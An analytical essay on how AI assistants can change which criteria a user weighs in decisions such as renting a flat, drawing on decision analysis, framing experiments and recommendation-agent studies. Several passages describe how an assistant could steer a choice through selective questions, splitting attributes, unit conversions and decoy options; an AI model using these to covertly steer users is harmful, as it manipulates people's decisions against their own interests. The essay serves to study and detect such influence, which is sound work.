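# AI assistants that change which criteria a user weighs in a decision

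## Criteria, weights and beliefs in a decision

People now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help them decide which flat to rent, whether to take a job in another city, or whether to leave a partner. An assistant can influence such a decision by changing what the person believes about the options. It can also change which criteria the person considers, and how much each one counts, without changing those beliefs. For example, someone who started out wanting a short commute may finish the conversation caring mostly about quiet, and rent a different flat, even though they learned nothing new about either flat.

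That kind of influence can help people, since they forget things that matter to them. It can also be manipulation, for instance if the company behind the assistant earns a commission on the quiet flat. To judge a particular case, we first need to say exactly what changed. Decision analysis, which breaks hard choices into parts and puts numbers on them, has a good tool for this.

### The weighted-sum model

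A criterion is a respect in which a person compares options, such as rent, quiet or loyalty to a partner. A score records how well the person believes an option does on a criterion, and a weight records how much that criterion counts relative to the others. The simplest model of evaluation multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

$$V(a) = \sum_j w_j \, s_j(a)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $s_j(a)$ is its score on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes this additive model as perhaps the most intuitive way of choosing on several criteria, but warns that it takes more conceptual care than one might expect from its arithmetic. Few people do the sum in their heads, but the model is useful because it separates the weights from the scores.

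Take a user who is choosing between two flats and scores them out of ten:

| | Commute | Quiet | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Flat B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Weight at the start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With weights of 0.5 for commute, 0.3 for quiet and 0.2 for rent, flat A scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.6 and flat B scores 5.6, so A ranks first. The user then discusses the choice with an assistant, mostly talking about sleep and noisy neighbours. The weights change to 0.3 for commute and 0.5 for quiet, with rent still at 0.2. Flat B now ranks first, with 6.4 to A's 5.4, although no fact about either flat has changed. This change in the weights is called a criterion shift.

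Suppose instead that the weights stay the same, but the assistant looks up the timetable and the user learns that A's commute deserves a 6. A falls to 5.1 and B wins with 5.6. This change in the scores is a belief change. Someone who saw only the signed lease could not tell whether the weights or the scores had changed, and researchers need special methods to separate the two.

A change in weights can also leave the final choice the same. With rent held at 0.2, the two flats tie when commute and quiet weigh 0.4 each, so a conversation that lowers the commute's weight from 0.5 to 0.42 changes how much the user cares about it but not which flat they choose. Morton similarly points out that an onlooker can see whether a person picks iced tea or iced coffee on a hot day, but not how strongly the person prefers it. The numbers in the model therefore depend partly on introspection.

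When the options are close, small changes in weight can change which one ranks first. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), British government guidance for policy analysts, works through a case with four options.

In that guidance, Option A beats Option C by 85 points to 78.5. If five percentage points of weight are moved from each of two other criteria to the one where C does best, C leads by 83 to 82.5.

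A weight also depends on the scale behind the scores. In an example from the same guidance, a family buying a car may regard safety as vital, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it doesn't help them choose between the cars. Similarly, rent in the flat example adds 1.2 to both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice. A user's answer to "how important is safety to you?" is therefore not a weight. And where scores run from the worst option on the list to the best, as they do in the guidance, a new option can rightly change a person's weights even if their concerns haven't changed.

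### Adding, dropping and reweighting

In a criterion shift, the user adds a criterion, drops one, or changes the weights of existing ones, as when the user moves weight from commute to quiet.

Suppose the assistant asks where the user's friends live. The user had not considered this, gives nearness to friends a weight of 0.2, and reduces the other weights proportionally. If A scores 2 on the new criterion and B scores 9, B wins by 6.28 to 5.68. If the user instead drops the commute and splits its weight between quiet and rent, raising them to 0.6 and 0.4, B wins by 7.2 to 4.2.

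Mathematically, adding or dropping a criterion is reweighting with a weight that starts or ends at zero, but the changes are rather different for the user. Reweighting involves criteria the user can already name and argue about, while an added criterion may be one the user had never thought of. A dropped criterion may go unmentioned until the user forgets it, which is probably the hardest change for them to notice. Because weights are shares of a whole, a criterion can also lose weight without anyone criticising it. For example, a user who comes to care more about quiet may give less weight to a short commute without having heard anything against short commutes.

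Adding a criterion often brings new beliefs with it, which makes it hard to separate a change in criteria from a change in beliefs. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, describe a novice who asks an assistant for hiking boots. The novice may not know that boots run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which terrain is safe. Once the assistant explains this, lug depth becomes a criterion. But the novice presumably cared about not falling all along, so if the criterion is "safety", the explanation changed a belief about which boots are safe. Both descriptions are correct, and which one applies depends on how finely one lists the criteria. That list is partly a matter of choice. Morton remarks that criteria need not really exist in the world, and that the people deciding have to discuss and agree on them.

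### Lasting values and active priorities

The weight a person gives to quiet when choosing a flat is specific to that decision, but more general values underlie it, such as security, achievement or care for others. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose theory identifies ten basic personal values, holds that people rank their values relative to one another and that this ranking characterises them as individuals. Most actions serve some values at the expense of others, and this trade-off guides what a person does. People are rarely conscious of the trade-off until an action brings two values they cherish into conflict. According to Schwartz, a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context.

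The condition about context allows change within an afternoon. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, distinguish a person's value hierarchy, which usually changes only over years, from value priorities, the values active during a particular judgment. In their example, a person is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner prefers to stay. An assistant may list considerations on both sides and still dwell on the career. That could give advancement more weight on the evening the person decides, without changing their long-term hierarchy. Rahman and colleagues tested for such a shift in an experiment with 200 adults.

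In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues make much the same distinction between "value traits", which guide a person over time and across situations, and "value states", which guide single acts. They measured the states directly, sampling 13,873 acts from the daily lives of 374 people.

Experiments also provide evidence that activating a value changes weights in the model's sense. In *Motivated Decision Making*, Verplanken and Holland (2002) primed environmental values by bringing them to mind before a choice. Participants then paid more attention to environmental information, gave it more weight, and made greener consumer choices. However, they found that values guided behaviour only if they were activated and central to the person's sense of self. So a prompt can probably activate a value that someone already holds much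 more easily than it can create a new one.

A temporary change in a user's priorities can have lasting results. The user might sign a lease or turn down a job while weighing the criteria differently, and then have to live with that decision after their old priorities return. Even if their deeper values are the same a month later, the conversation may have made a difference.

### Preferences that people build while choosing

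Users often don't start with weights as definite as the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 assumed in the flat example. Experiments on gambling did a lot to undermine the assumption that people hold reasonably well-defined values, which careful questions can elicit without changing them. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1980) described this assumption as an article of faith among researchers.

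*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews these experiments, including one that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers saw two bets. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet put a higher price on the second.

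Slovic's explanation is that the form of the question changes the weights. A price is an amount of money, so naming a price draws attention to the amounts one could win, while choosing gives more weight to the chance of winning. A later experiment supported this explanation. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when some of the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The effect can be much larger. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen that programme.

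The reversals persisted in experiments that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed around thirteen possible objections in order to discredit the finding. The two had suspected something like carelessness among the gamblers. The reversals disappeared in later experiments with markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so practice can apparently settle a preference. But most people choose a home or a career only a few times, so they get little practice of that sort.

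The alternative view, which psychologists call preference construction, is that people form preferences during the decision, whereas the older view held that they look up preferences they already have. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, trace this to limited mental capacity, which leads consumers to use whatever strategy suits the task. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, add that people build specific preferences out of more basic values, because nobody can know in advance what they want in every situation. Slovic's list of strategies includes discarding differences that seem inessential and adding new attributes to bolster one option, so people drop and add criteria even without an assistant.

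*Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999), an early paper on software advisers, reported that the background of a web page could change how important shoppers found a product's attributes. It also described online wine shops in which easy access to quality information made buyers less sensitive to price. Those buyers were happier with their wine when they later drank it, so a shop's layout can change how people weigh criteria and leave them better off. West and colleagues wanted electronic agents to act partly as tutors, explaining which features matter and helping clients discover what they prefer.

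Saracay and colleagues tested a modern version of the tutor's task with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference immediately or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help on at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study was small and counted any written preference as a success, so it cannot show that participants would stand by their new preferences later.

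It is also unclear whether such help uncovers a preference or creates one. In the formal model of Saracay and colleagues, each user has a target item fixed from the start, and the assistant helps the user become aware of features the target already has. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) covers cases with no such target. In what Villiger calls a hard choice, the best options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. The person decides by committing to one option, which creates a new reason for it, and an AI system can assist in that process.

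This makes a practical difference to anyone judging an assistant. Where a user had settled weights, an observer can in principle compare the weights before and after. Where the user had none, there is no earlier state to restore, and the assistant has helped to make the standard by which the user will judge the options. Slovic reports a parallel worry about doctors from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that a physician who informs a patient is also helping to construct the patient's preferences. MacLean wanted physicians to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, and offered no simple rules for it.</thinking>### Where the weighted sum breaks down

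A weighted sum is a compensatory strategy, meaning that strength on one criterion can always make up for weakness on another. Many real decisions are noncompensatory, meaning that an option's strong points don't offset its weak ones. *Jack of All Trades or Master of One* (2006), a paper on consumer choice, contrasts the two kinds of strategy. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) describe shoppers who rank the features and choose by the top one, and others who use a few requirements to eliminate most products before they compare the rest in detail.

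A user who refuses any flat that scores below 4 on quiet has ruled out flat A, however short its commute. An assistant could therefore reverse the choice just by suggesting a minimum score. The user's beliefs about the flats would not change, so this is closer to a criterion shift than to a belief change, even though it does not appear in the weights.

Adding up weighted criteria also fails when the value of one criterion depends on another. Morton imagines a house buyer who would use extra space for parties if the house were cheap. If the house is expensive, the buyer has no money left for parties, and the extra space only means more cleaning. No single weight for space fits both cases. An assistant that tells this buyer about a price cut may change how much space matters to them without changing their underlying concerns.

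Sometimes a person cannot score the options. Villiger calls a choice transformative when a person cannot know beforehand, even in principle, which option has the highest expected value, and argues that AI cannot supply that knowledge. A confident number from an assistant would be misleading in such a case, however the criteria are weighted.

People will not trade some things at all. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* describes work by Robin Gregory on distinguishing trade-offs that are merely difficult, where a decision aid may help, from those that are taboo, where others must respect a person's refusal. A user may treat loyalty to a partner as taboo to trade. If an assistant asks how much extra salary would make up for breaking a promise, any figure the user gives will fit into the formula, even if the user never thought money could make up for it.

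## Telling a change of criteria from a change of belief

Since the 1990s, political scientists have tried to work out whether news stories change people's opinions by changing their beliefs or by changing which considerations they treat as important. Someone judging an AI assistant faces the same problem, because they can see that a user's opinion changed, but either cause could explain it.

### How framing research separated importance from belief

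In framing research, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises some relevant considerations over others. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, ran two experiments on tolerance for the Ku Klux Klan. In the first, participants watched a local news story that presented a Klan rally either as a free speech issue or as a disruption of public order. Those who saw the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. The second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

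The researchers tested whether the stories worked by changing how readily ideas about free speech and public order came to mind, which psychologists call accessibility, or by changing how important public order seemed. The frames changed perceived importance but not accessibility, and Nelson and colleagues concluded that the frames worked through importance. That counts against the simplest explanation of emphasis, in which a consideration gains weight merely because it is fresh in the mind.

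Traditional theories treat persuasion as a change of belief. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, 1997) distinguishes framing from persuasion and reports an experiment in support of the claim that framing is "not merely persuasion". Nelson and Oxley (1999) used the terms "belief content" for what persuasion changes and "belief importance" for what framing changes. *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) illustrates the distinction with a new housing development. Convincing you that the development will help the local economy changes the content of a belief, while convincing you that the economy matters more here than the environment changes importance. The change in importance can happen whether you expect the economic effect to be good or bad.

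Belief content corresponds roughly to the scores in the flat example, and belief importance to the weights. *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects* (Hopkins and Mummolo, 2017) describes framing as the same kind of weighted sum. A person's attitude to the Klan rally is the sum of a favourable view of free speech and an unfavourable view of disorder, each multiplied by its weight, and a frame changes the weights.

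Druckman measured both importance and content, as Nelson and Oxley had. Students read a short statement about two proposals in Congress, one to increase assistance to the poor and one to decrease it. Some read a version about people in need, and others read one about government spending. The statement seemed to come from the website of either Colin Powell, the American general, or Jerry Springer, a talk-show host. A separate group had rated Powell the most knowledgeable and trustworthy of seven possible sources on this question and Springer the least.

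When attributed to Powell, the statement about need produced more support for assistance than the one about spending, and readers rated the well-being of the poor as more important. They also gave less importance to the idea that people should fend for themselves, though that difference was marginal. The importance they gave to government spending did not change, even though one statement was entirely about spending. Readers' beliefs about what extra assistance would do for the poor or for the budget did not differ significantly. When attributed to Springer, the same statements changed neither overall opinion nor any importance rating.

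This looks like a clear case of people changing how they weigh criteria without changing their beliefs, but only 41 of the people who read a Powell statement answered the questions about importance and content. With so few responses, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in belief.

Druckman's second experiment used articles about a Klan rally on a university campus, made to look like pages from *The New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*. Again, the frame changed readers' tolerance only when it appeared in the credible source, the *Times*. Among *Times* readers, those who saw the public safety article rated the importance of opposing racism at 6.67 out of 7, against 5.61 for those who saw the free speech article, so a Times article that emphasised safety raised the importance of a related consideration too. Someone checking an assistant should therefore measure more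 criteria than the one it emphasised.

The effect of a frame also depends on who is speaking. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, ran an experiment with 274 people on the framing of a Klan rally, and found that frames moved people with a strong ideological identity only when the source shared that identity. Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, notes that the large effects in this literature come mostly from one-sided messages, and lists competing frames among the things that alter them. In the experiments by Dennis Chong and James Druckman that Slothuus describes, people who knew little about politics sometimes missed a frame the first time but picked it up when it was repeated. In a long conversation with one assistant, a user meets the same frames many times and may meet few competing ones.

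### Evidence that both routes operate

Some framing researchers wanted to reserve the word "framing" for effects that work by changing how much importance people give a consideration. Slothuus objected that this settles by definition a question that should be tested by experiment. Suppose a news story presents a Klan rally as a threat to public order. One reader already knew that rallies can turn violent and now gives that danger more weight. Another reader of the same story had never thought of the danger and now has a new reason to oppose the rally.

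Slothuus tested this with students at Danish folk high schools, which offer courses but no degrees. They read one of two newspaper articles about a government bill to cut welfare benefits. One was headlined "More people to be forced into jobs" and the other "New bill creates more poverty". Both gave the same facts about the bill and mentioned each side's argument. A control group read about terrorism instead.

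After reading, participants gave their opinion of the bill, rated how important several considerations were, and answered questions about why people receive welfare. On a scale from 0 to 1, support in the control group averaged 0.44. The other two groups differed from it in opposite directions:

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Job article | Poverty article |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill | 0.55 | 0.36 |
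| Importance of an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Importance of nobody being poor | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Importance of limiting the cost | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Belief that recipients are to blame for their situation | 0.46 | 0.39 |

So the articles affected both importance and belief. When Slothuus controlled for both, the effect on support fell from 0.19 to 0.11, which suggests that around two-fifths of it came from the changes in importance and belief that the questions measured. Among the most politically aware participants, only importance accounted for the effect, while among the moderately aware both did. The least aware, and people with strong views about equality, showed no significant effect. These groups were small, between 49 and 92 people, and a significant result in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ.

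The shift in beliefs isn't surprising, because the articles differed in their claims about what recipients are like as well as in emphasis, despite the care Slothuus took to match them. In the job article, the employment minister says that some people "categorically refuse to take a job". In the poverty article, a head of social services says that most recipients are highly motivated. An assistant's answers will usually mix emphasis with factual claims at least as much.

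It is also hard to infer causes from such data. Participants had given their opinion of benefit cuts 5 to 14 days before reading the article, so Slothuus could show that opinions changed. But they answered the questions about importance and belief only after reading it, and Slothuus acknowledges that these answers can show differences between the groups but not change. A participant might also have turned against the bill first and then rated poverty as important to justify the new opinion, in which case the rating would be a result of the opinion and not its cause.

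*News framing and public opinion* (2012) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,537 people, and also found that framing worked through both routes, with belief content the more prominent. More knowledgeable people were affected more through both. This fits poorly with Slothuus's finding that the most aware responded only through importance, so neither pattern is a reliable guide to how a particular user will respond. But both experiments suggest that when someone emphasises a consideration and an opinion moves, one cannot assume that a change in weights explains it, because a change in beliefs may explain more.

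### Splitting one change into its parts

If both kinds of change happen in one conversation, the weighted sum makes it possible to calculate how much each contributed. Let $d_j$ be the difference between flat A's score and flat B's score on criterion $j$. A's overall advantage is then

$$D = \sum_j w_j \, d_j$$

In the flat example the differences start at 5 for commute, −5 for quiet and 0 for rent, so D = 0.5 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.0. When the weights and the differences both change, the change in D has three parts:

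$$\Delta D = \sum_j w_j \, \Delta d_j + \sum_j \Delta w_j \, d_j + \sum_j \Delta w_j \, \Delta d_j$$

A change in how a user rates an option can have three parts. The first is the change that the new beliefs would have produced under the old weights on the criteria. The second is the change that the new weights would have produced with the old beliefs. The third is an interaction, which appears only when the belief and the weight change on the same criterion.

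Suppose the user both talks about sleep and looks up the timetable, so that the weights on commute and quiet change places and A's commute score drops from 9 to 6. A's advantage goes from 1.0 to −1.9, a change of −2.9, made up as follows:

$$-2.9 = -1.5 - 2.0 + 0.6$$

The belief change contributes −1.5 and the criterion shift −2.0. The interaction is positive because A's three-point loss on commute has less effect now that commute counts for less.

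How to divide the 0.6 interaction between beliefs and weights is a matter of convention. If the user reads the timetable first, the change in belief accounts for −1.5 and the shift in weights for −1.4. If the conversation about sleep comes first, the shift in weights accounts for −2.0 and the change in belief for −0.9. Splitting the interaction evenly gives −1.2 for beliefs and −1.7 for weights. So the claim that "the assistant's emphasis caused most of the change" can be true on one ordering and false on another, and whoever makes it should give all three numbers.

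In the example, the timetable and the shift in weights were each enough to reverse the user's original preference and put B ahead. The user would therefore have chosen B even without the assistant's emphasis. A test that removes one factor at a time and looks only at the final choice would wrongly show that neither made a difference.

### Why a new pair of options helps

The calculation needs the weights and scores before and after the conversation. The signed lease shows only that D is now below zero.

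Knowing how strongly the user prefers B doesn't help either, because a change in weights and a change in belief can produce the same margin. The shift in weights alone takes D to −1.0. If the weights had stayed the same and the user had marked A's commute down from 9 to 5, D would also be −1.0, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −1.0.

The two users choose differently between flats that the conversation never touched. Suppose flat X scores three points higher on commute, flat Y scores three points higher on quiet, and the rent is the same. The user whose weights changed now gives commute 0.3 and quiet 0.5, so X's advantage is 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.6, and this user chooses Y. The user whose beliefs changed still applies the old weights, so X's advantage is 0.5 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.6, and this user chooses X.

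This works because a belief about A's timetable doesn't help the user compare X with Y, whereas the weights apply to any flat. It fails if the belief was more general. If the assistant said that buses in this city rarely run on time, the user might expect X's commute to be worse than described and pick Y without changing the weights. Researchers can address this by asking the user to score X and Y as well as choose between them.

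Choosing Y also doesn't rule out a belief change. The user who both talked about sleep and read the timetable will pick Y too, because their weights changed. A researcher would have to ask them to score A and B again to find out whether their beliefs changed as well.

The pair of options must suit the size of the shift being tested for. If X scores 3 higher than Y on commute and 3 lower on quiet, the user's choice shows only which of the two criteria weighs more. A user who lowered commute from 0.5 to 0.42 and raised quiet from 0.3 to 0.38 would still choose X. If X instead scores 4 lower on quiet, that user switches to Y (1.26 against 1.52), while someone with the original weights stays with X (1.5 against 1.2). A series of such pairs can narrow the weights down if there is something to compare the answers with, such as the same user's choices before the conversation.

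The new options should also resemble the old ones. In an experiment with 3,318 American adults, Hopkins and Mummolo tested how far framing effects spread. Participants read arguments by an unnamed senator about terrorism, crime, health care or economic stimulus, and said how much the government should spend on each of these and on aid to the poor. The terrorism argument raised support for anti-terrorism spending by 4 points on a 100-point scale. It raised support for spending on crime by less than half a point, indistinguishable from zero, even though the terrorism and crime arguments both appealed to security. The crime argument did raise support for anti-terrorism spending, by 3 points. No argument had a significant effect on views about aid to the poor.

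By analogy, a user who has come to weigh quiet more heavily in choosing a flat may not do so in choosing a hotel, let alone a job. Finding no change in those choices would not show that the assistant had no effect on the flat decision. A narrow effect is also not enough to show that weights changed, because someone who came to believe that an attack was likely would probably also want more money for fighting terrorism and not for much else. Hopkins and Mummolo cite critics who warn that common framing designs cannot separate framing from persuasion.

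### Criteria that serve other ends

People often care about a criterion because of what it leads to. A user may want quiet only in order to sleep. The weight on quiet then has two ingredients: how much the user cares about sleep, and how much they think quiet contributes to it. In symbols, with $u_k$ for the importance of end $k$ and $m_{jk}$ for the believed contribution of criterion $j$ to it,

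$$w_j = \sum_k u_k \, m_{jk}$$

with the results scaled so that the weights add up to 1. If an assistant tells the user that street noise harms sleep more than they had thought, $m$ goes up and so does the weight on quiet. The new pair of flats will register a criterion shift. Yet the user cares about sleep exactly as much as before and has only learned something, or been misinformed, about noise.

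One way to tell the two apart is to offer an option that allows good sleep without a quiet street, such as a flat on a loud street with a soundproof bedroom. A user who wants quiet only for sleep should be happy with it. Another way is to correct the claim about noise, if it was false, and see whether the user goes back to giving quiet less weight.

As with the hiking boots, this is a change of criteria if "quiet" is listed as the criterion, and a change of belief if "sleep" is. It is more useful to record that the user gives quiet more weight because they now believe that noise ruins sleep, so that someone else can check whether it does.

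### Weights that follow the range of options

When each criterion is scored from the worst option on the list to the best, adding an option can make it look as if the user's criteria have changed when they haven't. Suppose the flats on a user's list differ by up to 20 minutes in commute and 10 decibels in noise, and the user would always accept two extra minutes of travel for one decibel less noise. The 20-minute difference then matters as much to them as the 10-decibel difference, so commute and noise each get a weight of 0.5.

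Now the assistant adds a remote flat, and the commutes differ by up to 40 minutes. The weight on commute should rise to two-thirds and the weight on quiet fall to one-third. The user would still trade two minutes for one decibel, so their concerns have not changed. An observer should therefore keep the scales fixed, as the ten-point scores in the flat example do, or compare the rates at which the user trades one criterion for another.

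The same issue affects the framing experiments. Slothuus asked people how important various considerations were in debating benefit rates, without fixing how much poverty or how many jobs were at stake. Someone who read that the bill would make the poor even poorer could reasonably conclude that more poverty was at stake, and rate poverty as more important for that reason. The effect Slothuus attributed to changes in importance may therefore include some change in belief. The experiments give good evidence that emphasis changes what people say is important, but somewhat weaker evidence that it changes how much weight they give a consideration when their beliefs stay the same.

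### Mention taken as evidence

A user may also reason that because the assistant knows a lot about renting and keeps bringing up noise, noise must matter. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing effects in general are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. Druckman (2001) reviewed the evidence on framing and competence and similarly concluded that citizens mostly use frames in a competent, well-reasoned way, with isolated exceptions. The results with Powell and Springer fit this account. If emphasis worked only by drawing attention, Springer's emphasis should also have had some effect.

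The user may infer something about the options, for instance that flat A probably has thin walls. This is a belief change even if the assistant never mentioned A's walls. Or the user may infer that renters who ignore noise tend to regret it, and give quiet more weight because of that belief about renters. Asking the user to score the flats again should reveal the first inference but not the second.

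One way to detect a change of belief is to tell the user that the assistant brings up noise with everyone who asks about flats, whatever they say about themselves. The mention is then much weaker evidence about their own case, so a user who had treated it as a tip should put less weight on quiet again. If the weight doesn't change, the emphasis may have worked by drawing their attention to noise, or they may have thought about noise and decided that it matters to them. This test can't distinguish between those two explanations.

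### Whether judgments of importance are beliefs too

A more basic objection to the distinction comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what value judgments are. Cognitivists hold that to judge something important is to have a belief, which can be true or false. If they are right, a user who comes to think that quiet matters more than a short commute has changed a belief, and every change of criteria is a change of belief. The language of framing research gives this view some support. Nelson and Oxley use the term "belief importance", and in Druckman's housing example the speaker "convinces" someone that the economy matters more, as one might convince them of a fact.

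The practical distinction holds even if cognitivism is true, as it may well be. A belief change, as defined for the flats, concerns the options, and "quiet matters more than a short commute" isn't about flat A or flat B, even if it is a belief. Each option has its own scores, but the same weights apply to all of them. The two users who faced X and Y would choose differently whichever theory of value is correct.

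A second reply is that the two kinds of change call for different corrections. An assistant can use a bus timetable to correct a user's mistake about A's commute, but it can't look up how much quiet should matter to them, and knowing far more about buses gives it no obvious claim to know that better than they do. I find this reply less secure, because some scores can't be looked up either. An assistant might lead the person with a job offer in another city, whose partner wants to stay, to see the move as a betrayal, where before they saw it as an ordinary disagreement. Loyalty may matter to them as much as it did, but the move now scores worse on it. That is a belief change by definition, yet no record or measurement would settle who is right.

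A belief change may be impossible to check, and a criterion shift may be more than a matter of taste. If cognitivists are right, a shift in weights can correct a mistake, as when someone realises they had given too little weight to a promise to their partner.

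## How an assistant changes what a user weighs

An assistant can change how much weight a user gives each criterion before it recommends anything. If the user is choosing a flat, for example, the assistant may ask about one criterion and not another, describe noise in more detail than rent, or add a third flat to the list. Much of the best evidence on such effects predates chat assistants and comes from online shops, where researchers could change one feature of a page and see what people bought.

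### Asking about a criterion

In the early 2000s, some online shops had recommendation agents, programs that asked shoppers how much they cared about certain attributes and ranked the products to match. General Motors had one that asked car buyers about body type, acceleration, fuel economy and budget. An agent like this can ask about only some of the attributes that matter. Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray wanted to know whether shoppers would then give more weight to the attributes it asked about.

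In an experiment published in 2003, people shopped for a backpacking tent in an online store. One group told the store's shopping agent how important weight and warranty were to them, and the other group told it how important durability and fly fabric were. The agent then ranked the tents using only those two answers, although shoppers could still look at every tent. For some shoppers the more durable tents were heavier, so they had to make a trade-off, while for others the more durable tents were lighter.

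When there was a trade-off, the vast majority of people chose a tent that did well on the attributes the agent had asked about. The questions made no difference to what people chose when there was no trade-off.

Afterwards, the shoppers chose between new pairs of tents without the agent. Those whom its questions had swayed in the store showed a 48% greater preference for the attributes the agent had included than for the ones it had left out. These choices suggest that the shoppers' weights had changed, not just their opinion of one tent. The figure covers only people who had responded to the agent, so it overstates the effect on an average shopper.

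Häubl and Murray considered three explanations for the effect. Answering a question about durability may prime shoppers to think about it. The ranked list may make the included attributes easier to use. Or shoppers may infer that a store knows what matters to tent buyers and asks about it. Häubl and Murray favoured this last explanation because they thought the other two could not explain why the effect vanished when there was no trade-off.

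That argument looks weak. If the lightest tent is also the most durable, a shopper will buy it whatever weights they give to the two attributes, so their choice cannot show whether anything changed those weights. The later choices, made without a list, are better evidence, at least against the idea that the ranked list alone explains the results. Priming also usually fades quickly, although someone who stops to think about durability because of a prime may keep the preference.

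Another part of the experiment supports inference more directly, because shoppers apparently treated the agent's choice of questions as information. The researchers told some shoppers that the agent asked about attributes that other consumers considered important. They told others that consumers considered these attributes unimportant but that the attributes deserved some attention. The first group searched for 63 seconds and looked at 7.8 tents on average, compared with 84 seconds and 9.6 tents for the second.

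Designers of these agents tended to include attributes that they could express as numbers and that most products shared, which could leave out much of what people enjoy about a product. *When Electronic Recommendation Agents Backfire* reports an experiment in which using an agent led people to give too much weight to practical attributes and too little to pleasurable ones. The same research followed people for one to two weeks and found that those who had used an agent were less satisfied with their choice. In the wine shops described earlier, by contrast, easier access to information about quality left buyers happier with their wine.

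A chat assistant can ask about anything, including how a flat felt when the user walked in. But it might still favour rent and floor area, since those are the details listings contain.

### Making a criterion easier to notice or judge

A shop can sometimes change what people weigh without asking them anything. In *When Web Pages Influence Choice*, Mandel and Johnson (2002) changed the background pictures and colours of a web page. In one experiment, people shopping for a sofa first saw a page with either clouds or pennies in the background. Pretests had linked the clouds with comfort and the pennies with price. The shoppers who saw pennies preferred cheaper, less comfortable sofas.

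The backgrounds changed the choices of both novices and experts. Novices chose differently because the background affected what information they looked up, so they may have ended up with different beliefs about the sofas as well as different weights. The change in experts' choices didn't come from looking up different information, so experts are the clearer case of a criterion shift.

Many priming experiments from that period have failed to replicate, so the result deserves some caution. A chat window also has little visual background, so an assistant's wording probably matters more. *The Dark Side of Reviews* (Liu and Karahanna, 2017) summarizes experiments in which people gave more weight to an attribute when its description was more detailed or concrete. Splitting an attribute into parts can also increase its weight. On a dating website, "intelligence", "kindness", "generosity" and a sense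 of humour together got more weight than the single category "personality".

A bulleted answer could do the same with the two flats if the user treats every bullet as equally important. With one bullet each for commute, quiet and rent, the flats tie at 6. If the assistant splits quiet into street noise and noisy neighbours, and each flat's quiet score applies to both, quiet gets half the total weight and flat B wins by 6.5 to 5.25.

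People also rely more on information that is easy to use. Liu and Karahanna review research showing that shoppers give an attribute more weight when they can sort products by it. *The effects of attribute concreteness* (2014) reports that merchants can also influence choices by changing how attributes appear or by sorting products in advance. Such displays made shoppers more selective about the information they processed, and the shoppers searched less.

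Some criteria are hard to judge without something to compare them with. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, but people who saw only one offered more if it was the one that looked new. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, whereas a torn cover is obviously a defect. Similarly, a user may give little weight to a noise level in decibels when an assistant discusses flats one at a time, but far more when the assistant puts them side by side.

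An assistant can also translate a criterion into something the user cares about. Christoph Ungemach and colleagues studied this in 2017 using the fuel economy of cars, which also determines fuel costs and greenhouse gas emissions. When the description included an emissions rating, people who cared about the environment were more likely to choose an efficient car. They could in principle have worked out the same information from the fuel economy, but the rating seems to have reminded them of a value they already held and shown them which car served it.

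An assistant could tell a user that commuting 40 minutes each way takes about 300 hours over 225 working days. A user who had never done the sum may give the commute more weight, and be glad to have done so. But if the assistant converts the commute into hours per year and leaves the noise in decibels, it favours flat A, which is noisier but has the shorter commute, even though every figure is correct.

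### Changing the options on the list

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others, the target, but not clearly worse than the rest. To favour flat B, an assistant could add flat C, which has the same commute and rent as B but scores only 6 for quiet. Flat C is clearly worse than B but quieter than A, so it isn't clearly worse than A. This gives the user an easy argument for B. Someone with settled weights would ignore C when deciding between A and B.

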